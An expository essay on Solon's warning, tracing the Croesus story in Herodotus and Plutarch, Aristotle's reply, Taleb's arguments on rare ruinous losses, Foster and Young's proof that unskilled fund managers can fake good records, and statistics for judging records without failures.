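# Solon's warning: judging a strategy before its rare, large losses have appeared

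## Solon, Croesus and Aristotle's reply

Solon's warning is the rule that a strategy's good results so far do not show that it is good if a rare, very large loss is still possible. The name comes from an ancient Greek story in which Solon, the lawgiver of Athens, visits Croesus, the enormously rich king of Lydia, and refuses to call him happy before his life is over. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, opened *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) with the story and turned it into a rule about strategies that usually succeed and occasionally fail ruinously. The rule applies to any claim that something is safe because it has not gone wrong yet, including the claim some people now make about AI.

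The original story is about happiness, and philosophers since Aristotle have disagreed over what Solon meant. His remark contains two ideas, only one of which applies to strategies as well as lives.

### The story in Herodotus

The classic version is in the first book of Herodotus's *Histories*, from the fifth century BCE. Solon has given Athens new laws and gone abroad for ten years so that nobody can make him repeal them. He reaches Sardis, the Lydian capital, at the height of its wealth. Croesus has his servants show Solon the treasuries, then asks him who is the happiest man he has ever seen. Croesus expects to hear his own name, but Solon names Tellus of Athens.

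Tellus lived in a flourishing city, had good sons, saw all of them have children who grew up, and had enough to live on. He died in battle near Eleusis after helping to rout the enemy, and the Athenians buried him at public expense where he fell. Croesus, hoping for second place at least, asks who comes next. Solon names two brothers from Argos, Cleobis and Biton. Their mother had to get to a festival of Hera, but the oxen had not come in from the field, so the brothers put on the yoke and pulled her cart about eight kilometres to the temple. She prayed that the goddess would give them the best thing a human being can have. The brothers feasted, fell asleep in the temple and never woke up.

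Croesus loses his temper at this, and Solon replies by counting the days in a human life. He sets a life at seventy years of 360 days, or 25,200 days. He then adds a 30-day month every other year to keep the calendar in step with the seasons. Those 35 months add 1,050 days, for a total of 26,250, and he says no two of those days bring the same events. (The total is too high. A. D. Godley, who translated Herodotus' *Histories* in the 1920s, noted that it implies an average year of 375 days; seventy real years have about 25,570 days.) The error hardly affects Solon's argument that a life has a great many days and any of them can bring the reversal. Solon can see that Croesus is rich and rules many peoples, but he will not answer the question until he hears that Croesus has ended his life well. He says one must look to the end in every matter, because the god often gives people a glimpse of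 happiness and then ruins them.

Until a man is dead, then, Solon would call him "not happy but fortunate". Hollmann (2015), in *Solon in Herodotus*, explains that *eutychia*, good fortune, is a precondition for *olbos*, the happiness Solon has in mind, but that a man has *olbos* only if he still has his good fortune when he reaches a good end. The historian David Asheri, whom Segev (2013) quotes in *Uncovering the True "Wealth" of Happiness*, points out that both words cover the same goods: health, children, looks, strength and a decent income. With *eutychia* these goods are temporary, and with *olbos* they are secure. Solon can therefore accept that Croesus's treasure has value, and he even grants that a rich man can bear a disaster better than a poor one. But he won't call Croesus happy, because that word also covers the future, which he can't see.

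In Herodotus' account, Croesus sends Solon away as a fool for ignoring the present good. Later, the man appointed to protect Croesus' son Atys kills him, and Cyrus of Persia captures Sardis and puts Croesus on a pyre. There Croesus groans and says Solon's name three times. Cyrus sends interpreters to ask whom he is calling. While Croesus explains, the edges of the pyre are burning. Cyrus reflects that he too is only a man and that nothing men possess is secure, and he orders the fire put out. His men cannot put it out, but after Croesus prays to Apollo, a rainstorm does.

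Croesus tells the interpreters that Solon had been speaking about everyone, and most of all about people who think themselves happy, rather than about him in particular. Solon made no forecast and had not spotted a weakness in the Lydian army. His refusal to call Croesus happy would have been just as sound if Croesus had died peacefully.

### Plutarch's version and the dates

Plutarch retold the story more than five centuries later in his *Life of Solon*. In his version, Solon says that the Greeks have a modest sort of wisdom, which forbids them to admire a man's good fortune while it still has time to change. He compares calling a living man happy to crowning an athlete who is still competing. When Aesop, the writer of fables, who is also at court, advises him to talk to kings either rarely or pleasantly, Solon replies that it should be either rarely or usefully.

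On the pyre, Plutarch's Croesus makes a point that is missing from Herodotus. He says that losing his wealth was a greater evil than having it was a good, because the good was mostly a matter of talk and opinion, while the suffering at its loss is real. The count of days in Herodotus shows how many chances fortune has to turn. Plutarch adds that the turn can be so large that one bad day outweighs all the good ones before it.

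Even in antiquity, some critics said that the two men could not have met. Historians usually date Solon's laws to about 594 BCE and have traditionally dated Croesus' reign to 560–546, so Solon's ten years of travel would have ended more than twenty years before Croesus came to the throne. Plutarch keeps the story anyway, arguing that it is famous and well attested, that it suits Solon's character, and that thousands of people are still revising the chronological tables without reaching agreement. This defence is weak, since anyone inventing a story about Solon would have made it suit him.

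Recent research gives more support to Plutarch's distrust of the tables. Wallace (2016), in *Redating Croesus*, questions the fourteen-year reign on which the traditional dates rest. Sevens and fourteens recur throughout Herodotus' account of Croesus (the siege of Sardis lasts fourteen days, and twice seven young Lydians join the king on the pyre), so the number may be a storyteller's formula. Wallace argues that Croesus was already ruling in the 580s. Archaeologists at Sardis have since found physical support for this. Cahill, Bruce and colleagues (2025), in *A New Find of Croeseid Coins from Sardis*, describe nine of Croesus' silver coins, found with their owner's bones in the debris of the Persian conquest. All nine show more wear than fourteen years of use would produce.

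An earlier reign for Croesus makes a meeting with Solon possible, but it does not fix the chronology of Herodotus' itinerary, which also takes Solon to the court of Amasis, who became king of Egypt only around 570. The classicist David Branscome thinks the visit probably never happened and that Herodotus may have made it up, which still seems the likeliest view. Whether the visit happened does not affect the strength of Solon's reasoning.

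### Two readings

We can set aside the very literal interpretation that death itself makes people happy. The tale of Cleobis and Biton suggests it, since Solon remarks there that death is better for a human being than life. The commentary *Croesus and Solon* cites a suggestion by the scholar M. Lloyd that the story of Tellus shows that it is *safe* to call a man happy only when he is dead, while the story of the brothers shows that a man *is* happy only when he is dead. Aristotle found the second claim absurd, and little in Solon's long answer to Croesus depends on it.

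There are two possible reasons for Solon's advice to wait. On the knowledge reading, Croesus may already be happy, but happiness in Solon's sense has to last, and nobody can yet see whether his will. On the whole-life reading, happiness belongs to a whole life, as victory belongs to a whole match. Nobody has won at half-time, and likewise there is not yet any fact about Croesus' happiness for Solon to know.

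Suppose a truthful oracle had told Solon, on the evening of his visit, that the rest of Croesus' life would be splendid. On the knowledge reading, Solon's difficulty disappears and he can call the king happy at once, but on the whole-life reading he can say only that the life will turn out to be a happy one.

The texts support both readings. Herodotus' Solon says he has no answer until he hears how the life ended, which sounds like ignorance. Plutarch's athlete fits the whole-life reading, although Plutarch also calls the early verdict "insecure", a word that better suits a guess. T. H. Irwin, in *Permanent Happiness* (1999), finds both ideas in the story. One is that we cannot know that Croesus will be spared a reversal. But Solon also never considers the natural possibility that Croesus is happy now and might be unhappy later, so Irwin concludes that Solon must think of happiness as a condition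 of a whole life. Vinje (2022), in *Complete Life in the Eudemian Ethics*, draws a slightly different distinction, in which Solon is talking about what it takes to *call* someone happy and Aristotle about what it takes to *be* happy.

### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle took up Solon's advice about a century after Herodotus, in a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* titled *Can no one be called happy during life?* in one modern edition. His word for happiness is *eudaimonia*, which Smith (2026), in *The Rich Complexity of Eudaimonism*, describes as a stable good around which a person structures a life, rather than a passing feeling. Aristotle also considers it an activity, so he thinks it absurd to call the dead happy.

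Aristotle first questions whether even death is a safe point at which to judge a man's happiness. Most Greeks believed that a man's reputation and the fate of his children could still be good or bad for him after he died. If so, a dead man might become happy and wretched by turns as his descendants' fortunes rose and fell, which would be odd. But it would also be odd if their fortunes made no difference to him at all.

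Aristotle then raises a paradox. Suppose we follow Solon and say, only after Tellus has died, that he *was* happy. Then "Tellus is happy" was once true, but anyone following Solon's advice could not have said so while it was true. This is a problem for the whole-life reading, which denies that there was any such fact at the time. A defender could reply that the later verdict is about the life and not about any day in it, but Aristotle does not discuss that reply. The paradox is a much smaller problem for the knowledge reading, because many things are true before anyone is in a position to assert them.

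Aristotle next asks why people hesitate to call the living happy. They think of happiness as lasting, and they see fortunes change. If we judged a man by his current luck, we would keep calling him happy, then miserable, then happy again, and the happy man would be a kind of chameleon. Solon's remedy is to wait until the man's luck can no longer change. Aristotle concludes instead that we should not judge happiness by luck. A human life needs some luck, but virtuous activity is what makes it happy, and nothing else people do is so durable. It lasts better even than knowledge of the sciences, because happy people engage in it continually and so do not forget it. A good person makes the best of whatever luck brings, as a good general does with the army he has and a good shoemaker with the hides he gets.

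Aristotle accepts that many great misfortunes can still crush and disfigure a happy life, both through the pain they bring and through the activities they prevent, though small strokes of luck change nothing. His example is Priam, the last king of Troy, who in old age lost his city, his family and his life. Aristotle says a good man in Priam's position will never be truly miserable, because he will never do anything hateful, but he will not be blessed either. If he recovers his happiness at all, it will take a long time and many fine achievements. Irwin infers that Priam was happy until his misfortunes, since a man who can lose happiness and regain it must have had it before, whereas on the view Irwin attributes to Solon, Priam was never happy.

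Aristotle is less firm in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he praises Solon's advice because nothing incomplete is happy. Most scholars take him to mean that happiness requires a whole lifetime. Vinje argues instead that a life must be able to become complete before it ends, because Aristotle counts being happy, like seeing, among the activities that are complete at every moment. Furlan (2016), in *Happiness and Death in Aristotle's Ethics*, traces the ambiguity of the reply in the *Nicomachean Ethics* to the same tension between happiness as an activity that needs no time to be complete and happiness as something that needs a complete life.

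At the end of the chapter Aristotle asks whether we must add that the happy man will go on living this way and die accordingly. He makes a large concession by admitting that the future is obscure to us, and settles for calling such people happy "in a human way". He has given good reasons to think that whether someone is happy is a present fact that depends mostly on character, but he has not shown that an observer can tell whether the happiness will last. Someone at Priam's court ten years before the war, who knew the king's character perfectly, could not have ruled out the fall of Troy. Aristotle does improve on Solon in one practical respect, because he examines what produces the good days and how stable it is, while Solon looks only at how things turn out.

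### From lives to strategies

Here, a strategy means any way of acting that someone keeps repeating. Whether it is good depends on the odds it faces and the size of the gains and losses, which can be set from the first day. The strategy is then already good or bad, however things turn out, but the results so far may not show which. So the knowledge reading of Solon's warning is the one that applies to strategies.

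Suppose a household saves $200 a year by skipping its yearly boiler inspection, that this adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a fire that destroys the $500,000 house, and that the insurer will not pay because nobody checked the boiler. The chance of a rare, extreme outcome such as this fire is a *tail risk*. After twenty years, about 98 out of every 100 such households would still have a *clean record*, a history in which the loss in question has not yet happened, and each of them would have saved $4,000.

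The *expected value* of a strategy is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here it is the $200 saving minus a thousandth of $500,000, a loss of $300 a year. The 98 households have gained money every year from a strategy that loses money on average. *Ruin* is a loss after which the strategy, or whoever depends on it, cannot continue. The household that has the fire can no longer save money by neglecting its boiler, and at $200 a year it would need 2,500 years of savings to buy back the house.

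## Taleb's use of the story: frequent small gains and rare large losses

Part I of Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness* is titled "Solon's Warning" and opens with the visit to Croesus. Taleb quotes Solon's speech about the "numerous misfortunes that attend all conditions" from the Dryden–Clough translation of Plutarch, not Herodotus's version, in which Solon counts the days in a man's life.

Taleb credits Solon with three ideas. The first is that things gained by luck can be lost by luck, often quickly. Taleb is even more interested in the reverse, that things gained with little help from luck are less vulnerable to it, which is close to Aristotle's appeal to stable character. The second idea is that past cases cannot rule out a rare event, which philosophers call the problem of induction. However many white swans someone has seen, the next one may be black. The third, which Taleb calls the skewness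 issue, is that frequent success is worthless if the loss from failure is too large to bear.

Solon's speech says that fortunes change and that the future is uncertain. The point about skewness is mostly Taleb's addition, though Croesus' remark on the pyre about his lost wealth, in Plutarch's account, comes close to it. Of these ideas, skewness matters most for strategies because it concerns the size of a loss as well as the chance of one.

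### A bet that usually wins

*Negative skew* is a pattern of frequent small gains and rare large losses. Taleb's example is a bet with 999 chances in 1,000 of winning $1 and one chance in 1,000 of losing $10,000. On average, the bet loses about $9 a play (0.999 × $1 − 0.001 × $10,000). Taleb concludes that the frequency of the profit is irrelevant and "it is the magnitude of the outcome that counts" (quoted in Wealest's *Asymmetric Outcomes*).

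Someone who makes this bet every trading day makes it about 250 times a year. The chance of avoiding the large loss is 78% over one year and 37% over four. If 1,000 people each make the bet daily for one year, about 779 of them gain $250, and the other 221 are down by at least $9,751. The average result is a loss of about $2,250, but the 779 have seen only gains. It takes 693 bets, or nearly three years, before a person is more likely than not to have had the large loss.

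Taleb (2012), in *Why We Don't Know What We Talk About When We Talk About Probability*, recalls a character in his earlier book who says that a market is much more likely to rise than to fall, but who has placed trades that pay off if it falls. The same arithmetic shows why these trades can make sense. Suppose the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 10%. It will probably rise, but its expected change is −1.2%. Taleb thinks that before the 2008 crisis, banks wrongly made it their mission to be profitable most of the time, while accepting a small chance of disaster that made their expected return negative.

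Even someone with plenty of data can miss a bad average when the losses are rare. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) calculate how often a negatively skewed result beats its own average. It does so 69% of the time for one moderately skewed curve, and over 90% of the time when losses follow the "eighty-twenty" pattern, in which the worst fifth of cases accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Such losses are *fat-tailed*, meaning that rare extreme values make up much of the total or average. Anyone who judges such a strategy by a typical result will overestimate it.

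Taleb goes too far when he calls frequency irrelevant, because expected value depends on both the probabilities and the amounts. Strategies with negative skew aren't always bad, either. Insurers collect small premiums and occasionally pay large claims, and they can profit from doing so. The 7 Circles' *Fooled By Randomness 1*, a blog post on the book, argues that people dislike losses so much that they overpay for protection against market crashes. The sellers can then make money on average, provided they are prepared for a crash.

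If the prize in Taleb's bet were $20 instead of $1, the expected value would be a gain of $9.98 a play, and a large company could take the bet thousands of times. But an early loss would ruin someone whose whole fortune is $10,000, and they couldn't keep playing to benefit from the favorable average. Taleb's phrase about failure that is "too costly to bear" covers this risk, which expected value alone doesn't show.

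### Nero and John

Taleb illustrates the difference with two invented traders. Nero Tulip earns about $1 million in an average year and saves half of it after tax. He closes any trade once it has lost a set amount. He never sells "naked options", contracts that earn the seller a fee now but can require very large payments later, which the seller has set nothing aside to cover. He also never risks losing more than about $1 million, however unlikely the loss. This last rule is useful because he can follow it without knowing the odds.

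Nero fears "blowing up", which is traders' slang for losing more than they ever expected to, so much that they have to leave the business. This is ruin in the sense already defined, and Nero gives up a good deal of income to avoid it. In 1993 he had a poor year while other traders at his firm did much better. The firm cut the capital he could trade with and made him feel unwelcome, so he moved to another firm. In the autumn of 1994, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates, bond markets crashed around the world and the traders who had outperformed him all blew up.

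John, who lives across the street from Nero and is much richer, trades high-yield bonds. These pay extra interest because the companies that issue them are more likely to default. According to the outline in Book Summaries' *Fooled by Randomness*, he amasses about $16 million, trades with borrowed money, buys more when prices fall, and is ruined in the summer of 1998.

Taleb made up both men and chose how their careers would end, so the story illustrates his point but isn't evidence for it. It also shows how an employer can make the problem worse. Nero's firm gave more capital to the traders with the best recent results, and in 1993 those were the traders taking the risk that ended their careers a year later.

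### Alternative histories

To tell the two apart before 1998, Taleb would have an employer look at *alternative histories*, his name for the other ways events could have gone, and judge a decision by all of them together. In his example, which Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb on the Notion of Alternative Histories* reprints, a bored tycoon offers someone $10 million to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. The player ends up rich in five of the six equally likely histories and dead in the other, but everyone else sees only the history that happens. If the player wins, a journalist may well write an admiring profile.

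A man of twenty-five who plays Russian roulette once a year has about a 1% chance (five-sixths to the 25th power) of reaching his fiftieth birthday. Out of 1,000 such players, about ten would survive, each with $250 million. Taleb compares them with a dentist, whose money buys the same things but who would have done reasonably well in nearly all the alternative histories.

The example also changes Solon's advice. Solon told Croesus to wait for the end, but waiting would not help anyone judge Russian roulette. A player who retires at fifty with $250 million has reached a good end, yet the game was just as bad as on the day he started. Anyone who knows the odds can see this before the first shot. The changed advice is to judge a strategy by its possible outcomes, which people can do now.

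The error Solon warns against resembles two better-known ones, outcome bias and survivorship bias. Outcome bias is judging a past decision by how it turned out, whereas Solon's warning concerns a strategy whose largest possible loss has not yet happened. Survivorship bias comes from studying only the people who have not failed, but Solon's warning applies even to a single person whose complete record is public.

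Real risks are harder to judge than the tycoon's offer because the odds are hidden. Taleb compares reality to a revolver with hundreds or thousands of chambers, and says that after a few dozen safe shots people forget there is a bullet. With one bullet in 1,000 chambers, the man who plays every birthday has a better than 97% chance of reaching fifty, so an observer could learn very little about the game from his survival. The roulette example doesn't answer the statistical question of how much can be inferred from a clean record when the odds are unknown.

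Another weakness of judging a strategy by its possible outcomes is that it works only for the outcomes somebody has thought to include. Taleb shows this in an epilogue called "Solon Told You So". As SuperSummary's *Fooled By Randomness* relates it, Nero has recovered from cancer and is making more money than ever in London. To avoid the terrible traffic on his way to work, he gets a licence to fly a helicopter instead of taking the train, and he dies when it crashes. He had spent his career limiting how much a market crash could hurt him, but none of his rules covered the journey to the office.

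### Paying people for gains

Rare losses can stay hidden by chance, but people also have reasons to choose strategies that hide them, especially when they earn a share of the gains and someone else bears the losses. Taleb and Sandis calculate what an agent in this position can expect to earn.

Suppose the agent gets a fixed share of every gain, pays nothing towards any loss, and loses the job at the first loss. Let F be the chance of a gain in each period. The average number of gains before the first loss is F/(1 − F), so if the arrangement can run long enough, the agent's expected earnings are

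share × average gain × F/(1 − F).

This formula doesn't include the size of the loss. Suppose an agent with a 20% share makes Taleb's $1 bet for a client. F is 0.999, so the agent can expect 999 gains before the loss and earn about $200 from them. The client can expect to collect $999, lose $10,000 and pay the agent's $200. If the possible loss were $10 million, the agent would still expect to earn about $200.

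Suppose instead that the agent has a good strategy, which gains $10 in 60% of periods and loses $5 in the rest. The client makes $4 a period on average. But F/(1 − F) is now only 1.5, and the agent can expect to earn $3 in total before being dismissed at the first loss. An agent who cares only about pay will choose the bet that ruins the client.

Few clients dismiss anyone over a first small loss, so the formula exaggerates. Nero's treatment in 1993 is a milder version of the same thing, and he lost his place at the firm because of it, even though he had avoided the risk that later ruined his colleagues. Taleb and Sandis add that success attracts more money, so the amount at risk tends to grow until the loss arrives. Their example is IndyMac, a lender whose risks kept increasing until it failed in the subprime mortgage crisis. They also mention a May 2013 news report that JPMorgan, like Bank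 of America, had a perfect trading record for the quarter. The report did not reassure them, because they argue that banks earn steadily for long periods and then lose all their accumulated profits in a short episode, as in 2008.

### How an unskilled manager can copy a skilled one

Choosing managers with outstanding records may not protect an investor from this. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can copy any such record, often with high probability. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools, and many do not tell investors what they hold.

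In the proof, a skilled manager multiplies a fund's value each year by x, over and above what a safe investment pays. For a manager who beats the safe return by 3%, x is 1.03. The unskilled manager starts with w dollars and picks an event with probability 1 − 1/x, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He sells options on it, each of which pays its buyer $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so the fair price of each option is 1 − 1/x dollars. He holds enough cash to pay every buyer in full. His w dollars plus the proceeds of the sale cover exactly xw options.

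With probability 1/x the event does not happen. The manager keeps all the cash, and the fund has grown by the factor x, exactly as the skilled manager's has. If the event does happen, he pays out everything and the fund is worth nothing. Since xw dollars with probability 1/x is worth w dollars on average, he has added no value at all. He can repeat the trick every year, and his chance of matching the skilled manager for T years is 1/x multiplied by itself T times. Foster and Young give the chances for various targets:

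| Yearly return above the safe rate | Chance of faking it for 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Very high returns over a long period are hard to fake. But a manager with no skill has a 74% chance of beating the safe rate by 3% a year for ten years, and many investors would be delighted with that return.

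In Foster and Young's example, a man called Oz starts a fund with $100 million. He sells about 111 options for $100,000 each, and each option pays $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year. He puts all the money into Treasury bills that yield 4%. Nine times out of ten the event does not happen, and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million. If it does happen, he pays out $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million.

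Oz charges the customary 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%. After those fees, the fund grows by 11.2% in every year without a crash. He has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one, and his expected fees over that time are more than $19 million. His investors' expected return in the first year is about 4.4% before fees, hardly more than Treasury bills would have paid them. Almost all of that return goes to fees.

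Foster and Young doubt that real managers use anything so transparent, but they cite work by Andrew Lo on a more realistic version, in which the manager sells options that pay out if the S&P 500 index of American shares drops by more than about 7% within one to three months. They also cite Agarwal and Naik, who found that many hedge funds' returns resemble those from selling such options. That resemblance is evidence of hidden tail risk but not of deceit, because a manager who exposes investors to these losses may sincerely believe that a crash is less likely than the market price implies.

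### Why changing the fees is not enough

Delaying managers' bonuses does not separate skilled managers from those who fake their returns. Suppose a manager receives nothing for ten years and then takes 20% of whatever the fund has earned beyond a safe investment, which doubles in that time. Someone who fakes an extra 3% a year still has a 74% chance of collecting 13.8% of the fund's original value. Requiring managers to put their own money into the fund does not separate the two groups either, and managers may be able to offset their stake with private trades elsewhere.

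Penalties look more promising, but they deter skilled managers too. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million, which the investors keep if the fund fails. A skilled manager who can beat the safe return by 3% a year could have made an extra $3.4 million with that money over ten years, so she will not take the job for a smaller fee. The unskilled manager has a 26% chance of losing the deposit, an expected cost of about $2.6 million, and a 74% chance of earning the fee, so the gamble is worthwhile for him if the fee is more than $3.4 million. The two thresholds are the same whatever the size of the deposit. This part of the proof assumes that the unskilled manager cares only about the average result. One who feared losing $10 million would need a higher fee, so penalties could still deter some unskilled managers.

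In a revised version of the paper, Foster and Young (2008) say their result holds unless investors have specific knowledge of the strategies that managers are using. The final version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), keeps this condition and concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers solely by their past returns. An investor who could see that Oz had sold 111 options on a one-in-ten event could work out the alternative histories on the first day, without waiting for the crash.

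Getting that knowledge may be difficult, since Foster and Young think that more complex schemes could survive even a detailed audit. In a newspaper article, *Hedge Fund Wizards* (2007), they suggest requiring managers to keep investors informed of how much they could lose. Alternatively, a manager could guarantee that losses will not exceed a stated limit, much as a carmaker offers a warranty. Like Nero's $1 million rule, which also limits losses, a guarantee would protect investors even if nobody knew the odds, as long as the manager had the money to honour it.

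## What a record without failures can show

Most people who have to judge a strategy can see only its results, and a strategy with a tail risk may not have had a large loss yet. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much risk is still consistent with a record of a given length without such a loss, but the rule depends on assumptions that often fail for rare, large losses.

### The rule of three

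In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a medical article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Under their rule of three, if none of n trials has failed, we can be 95% confident that the chance of failure per trial is at most about 3/n.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains where the 3 comes from. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

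(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good for more than 30 trials, and even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%. The derivation assumes that the trials are independent, that p is the same in all of them, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. It also ignores how bad a failure would be.

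Eypasch, a surgeon, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None reported a death or lost limb caused by the surgeon injuring a major blood vessel, yet the upper limits on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) note that after no events among n patients, three could quite possibly occur among the next n.

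Taleb's bet, which wins $1 or loses $10,000, makes money on average only if the chance of a loss is below 1 in 10,001. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low, a player would need about 30,000 plays without a loss, which would take about 120 years at one play per trading day.

### Absence of evidence

Taleb's glossary to *The Black Swan* (2007) defines the "round-trip fallacy" as confusing absence of evidence with evidence of absence. Bayesian statisticians, who start with a probability for each hypothesis and revise it as data come in, reply that a record without failures must count at least a little in a strategy's favour, because a dangerous strategy is more likely than a safe one to have failed by now.

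Both sides can be right, as a calculation shows. Suppose an observer knows that a strategy is either harmless, always winning $1, or Taleb's bet, and considers the two equally likely at first. A play without a loss is certain if the strategy is harmless and has a probability of 0.999 if it is Taleb's bet, so each such play multiplies the odds that the strategy is the bet by 0.999.

| Clean plays so far | Chance that the strategy is the bet | Expected value of the next play |
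|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −$4.00 |
| 250 | 44% | −$3.38 |
| 1,000 | 27% | −$1.69 |
| 2,200 | 10% | about $0 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | +$0.93 |

Every clean play is evidence of safety, but a full year of daily success lowers the observer's probability that the strategy is unsafe only from 50% to 44%. Playing on has a positive expected value only after about 2,200 clean plays, or nearly nine years. If the loss is ten times larger and ten times rarer, the bet is almost exactly as bad on average, but reaching that point takes about 22,000 clean plays, or 88 years. The less likely a failure was to have appeared by now, the less its absence shows, so a clean record is weak evidence against a very rare loss.

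The answer here is 2,200 plays rather than the 30,000 needed under the rule of three, partly because the observer knew that there were only two possibilities. Someone who began by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely would need about 10,000 clean plays before the next one had a positive expected value. With another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, it would be about 5,000. (A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing the data.)

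*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much this choice can matter, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Now suppose a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure its risk is below 0.75%. The 167 clean cases then lower the doctor's estimate from 0.15% to 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%.

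The estimate changes this much after only 167 patients because the doctor's starting opinion is weak, equivalent to having seen 28 patients. If it were equivalent to having seen 5,000, the estimate would fall only from 0.15% to 0.145%.

Winkler and his co-authors also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When the rule-of-three limit was used as the test's false-alarm rate, the chance that she had the disorder was below 2%. With an estimate that also drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test, it was about 5%. The upper limit understated the risk to the child because it set the false-alarm rate too high.

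Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, objects that Bayesian methods need a reliable prior, which people seldom have for rare, extreme events. The doctor could base a prior on experience with the old agent, but someone judging a new kind of strategy may have nothing comparable.

### When the size of the loss is unknown

The calculations so far took the $10,000 loss as given. Suppose instead that losses start at $10,000 and follow a Pareto distribution, the mathematical form of the "eighty-twenty" pattern. The chance that a loss exceeds x times the minimum is then 1/xᵃ, where a lower exponent a means fatter tails. With an exponent of 1.15, the average loss is 7.7 times the minimum, or about $77,000. The share of losses smaller than the average is

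1 − ((a − 1)/a)ᵃ,

which gives the figure of just over 90% already quoted from Taleb and Sandis. (The formula they print leaves out the outer exponent and would give 87%.)

Even the first loss may not correct a false impression of the strategy. Half of these losses are below about $18,000, so someone who has waited years for the first one may be relieved that it is so affordable. After ten losses, there is still a 36% chance that none has reached the long-run average.

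Taleb calculates that an average that takes 30 observations to settle down under the bell curve needs at least 100 billion under the eighty-twenty pattern. The number required changes sharply with the distribution's exponent. For one-sided distributions, it is about 740 at an exponent of 1.5 and 1.9 million at 1.25.

Estimating the tail exponent from the large losses that have occurred, then calculating the average from it, is better than simply averaging the record. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo did this for deaths in wars and got averages more than three times those in the historical record. But this method can't be used on a record that contains no large losses.

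### When the type of risk is unknown

The Pareto distribution was itself an assumption. In *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution*, Taleb and Pilpel (2004) argue that trying to justify such an assumption from results alone is circular, because we need enough data to identify the distribution, but we need to know the distribution to tell whether we have enough data.

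In one thought experiment, somebody behind a veil runs a hidden program and hands out the results. The program could be one of four kinds. The first throws a die, whose results cannot go below 1 or above 6, so the average soon becomes clear. The second draws from a bell curve, where extreme results are possible but so rare that they hardly affect the average. The third usually draws from a bell curve but occasionally, perhaps once in 1,000 draws, from a different distribution with enormous values. The fourth keeps changing unpredictably, or behaves as if it did, and has no stable average.

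Until the first enormous value appears, someone who sees only the data cannot tell a plain bell curve from one with occasional jumps. Quiet days cannot establish that the curve is plain, however many there are, though one huge move is enough to rule it out. Taleb compares this to the way a criminal can pass for an honest person much more easily than an honest person can pass for a criminal.

An extreme move can be much stronger evidence against a bell curve than a day without one is for it. Taleb heard partners in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, explain its losses as a "ten sigma" event, a move of ten standard deviations. The chance of such a move is about 1 in 10²³ under a bell curve and 1 in 203 under a fat-tailed alternative that Taleb considers. Someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the bell curve should, after one such move, put its probability at about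 two in a quadrillion. A day without such a move multiplies the odds of the fat-tailed alternative by only 202/203.

Taleb and Pilpel conclude that if we can't rule out the program with jumps or the changing one, we can't give future results any specific probability. This is too strong as a general claim, since the observer who knew there were only two possibilities could calculate the probabilities. Their conclusion applies to someone who knows only the results, and they admit that people often know more. For example, even after a million tosses of a coin, we need some knowledge of physics to rule out that it will explode like a nuclear bomb on the next toss.

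A record without failures can also mislead when the system that produced it is changing. From the 1980s the economy was so steady that economists called the period the "great moderation", but financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another. Data from those years misled people about 2008, and having data from many firms didn't help, because the same shock could hit all of them. Similarly, if ten thousand houses on one flood plain stay dry for a year, that is closer to one trial than to ten thousand.

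A good record can also lead people to drop the precautions that helped produce it. Taleb argues that terrorism kills few people partly because governments pay it so much attention, so the low number of deaths is a poor reason for governments to stop paying attention.

### When the first failure is ruin

With $10,000 bets, an observer can learn from somebody else's loss. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, consider harms so large that nobody would be left to learn from them. They argue that if evidence means having experienced the harm, evidence of ruin must come too late. They would therefore put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action suspected of causing severe, widespread harm, and forbid the action unless science is nearly certain that it is safe.

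They also argue that small risks of ruin accumulate. Someone who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined, and with endless repetition ruin becomes certain. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it.

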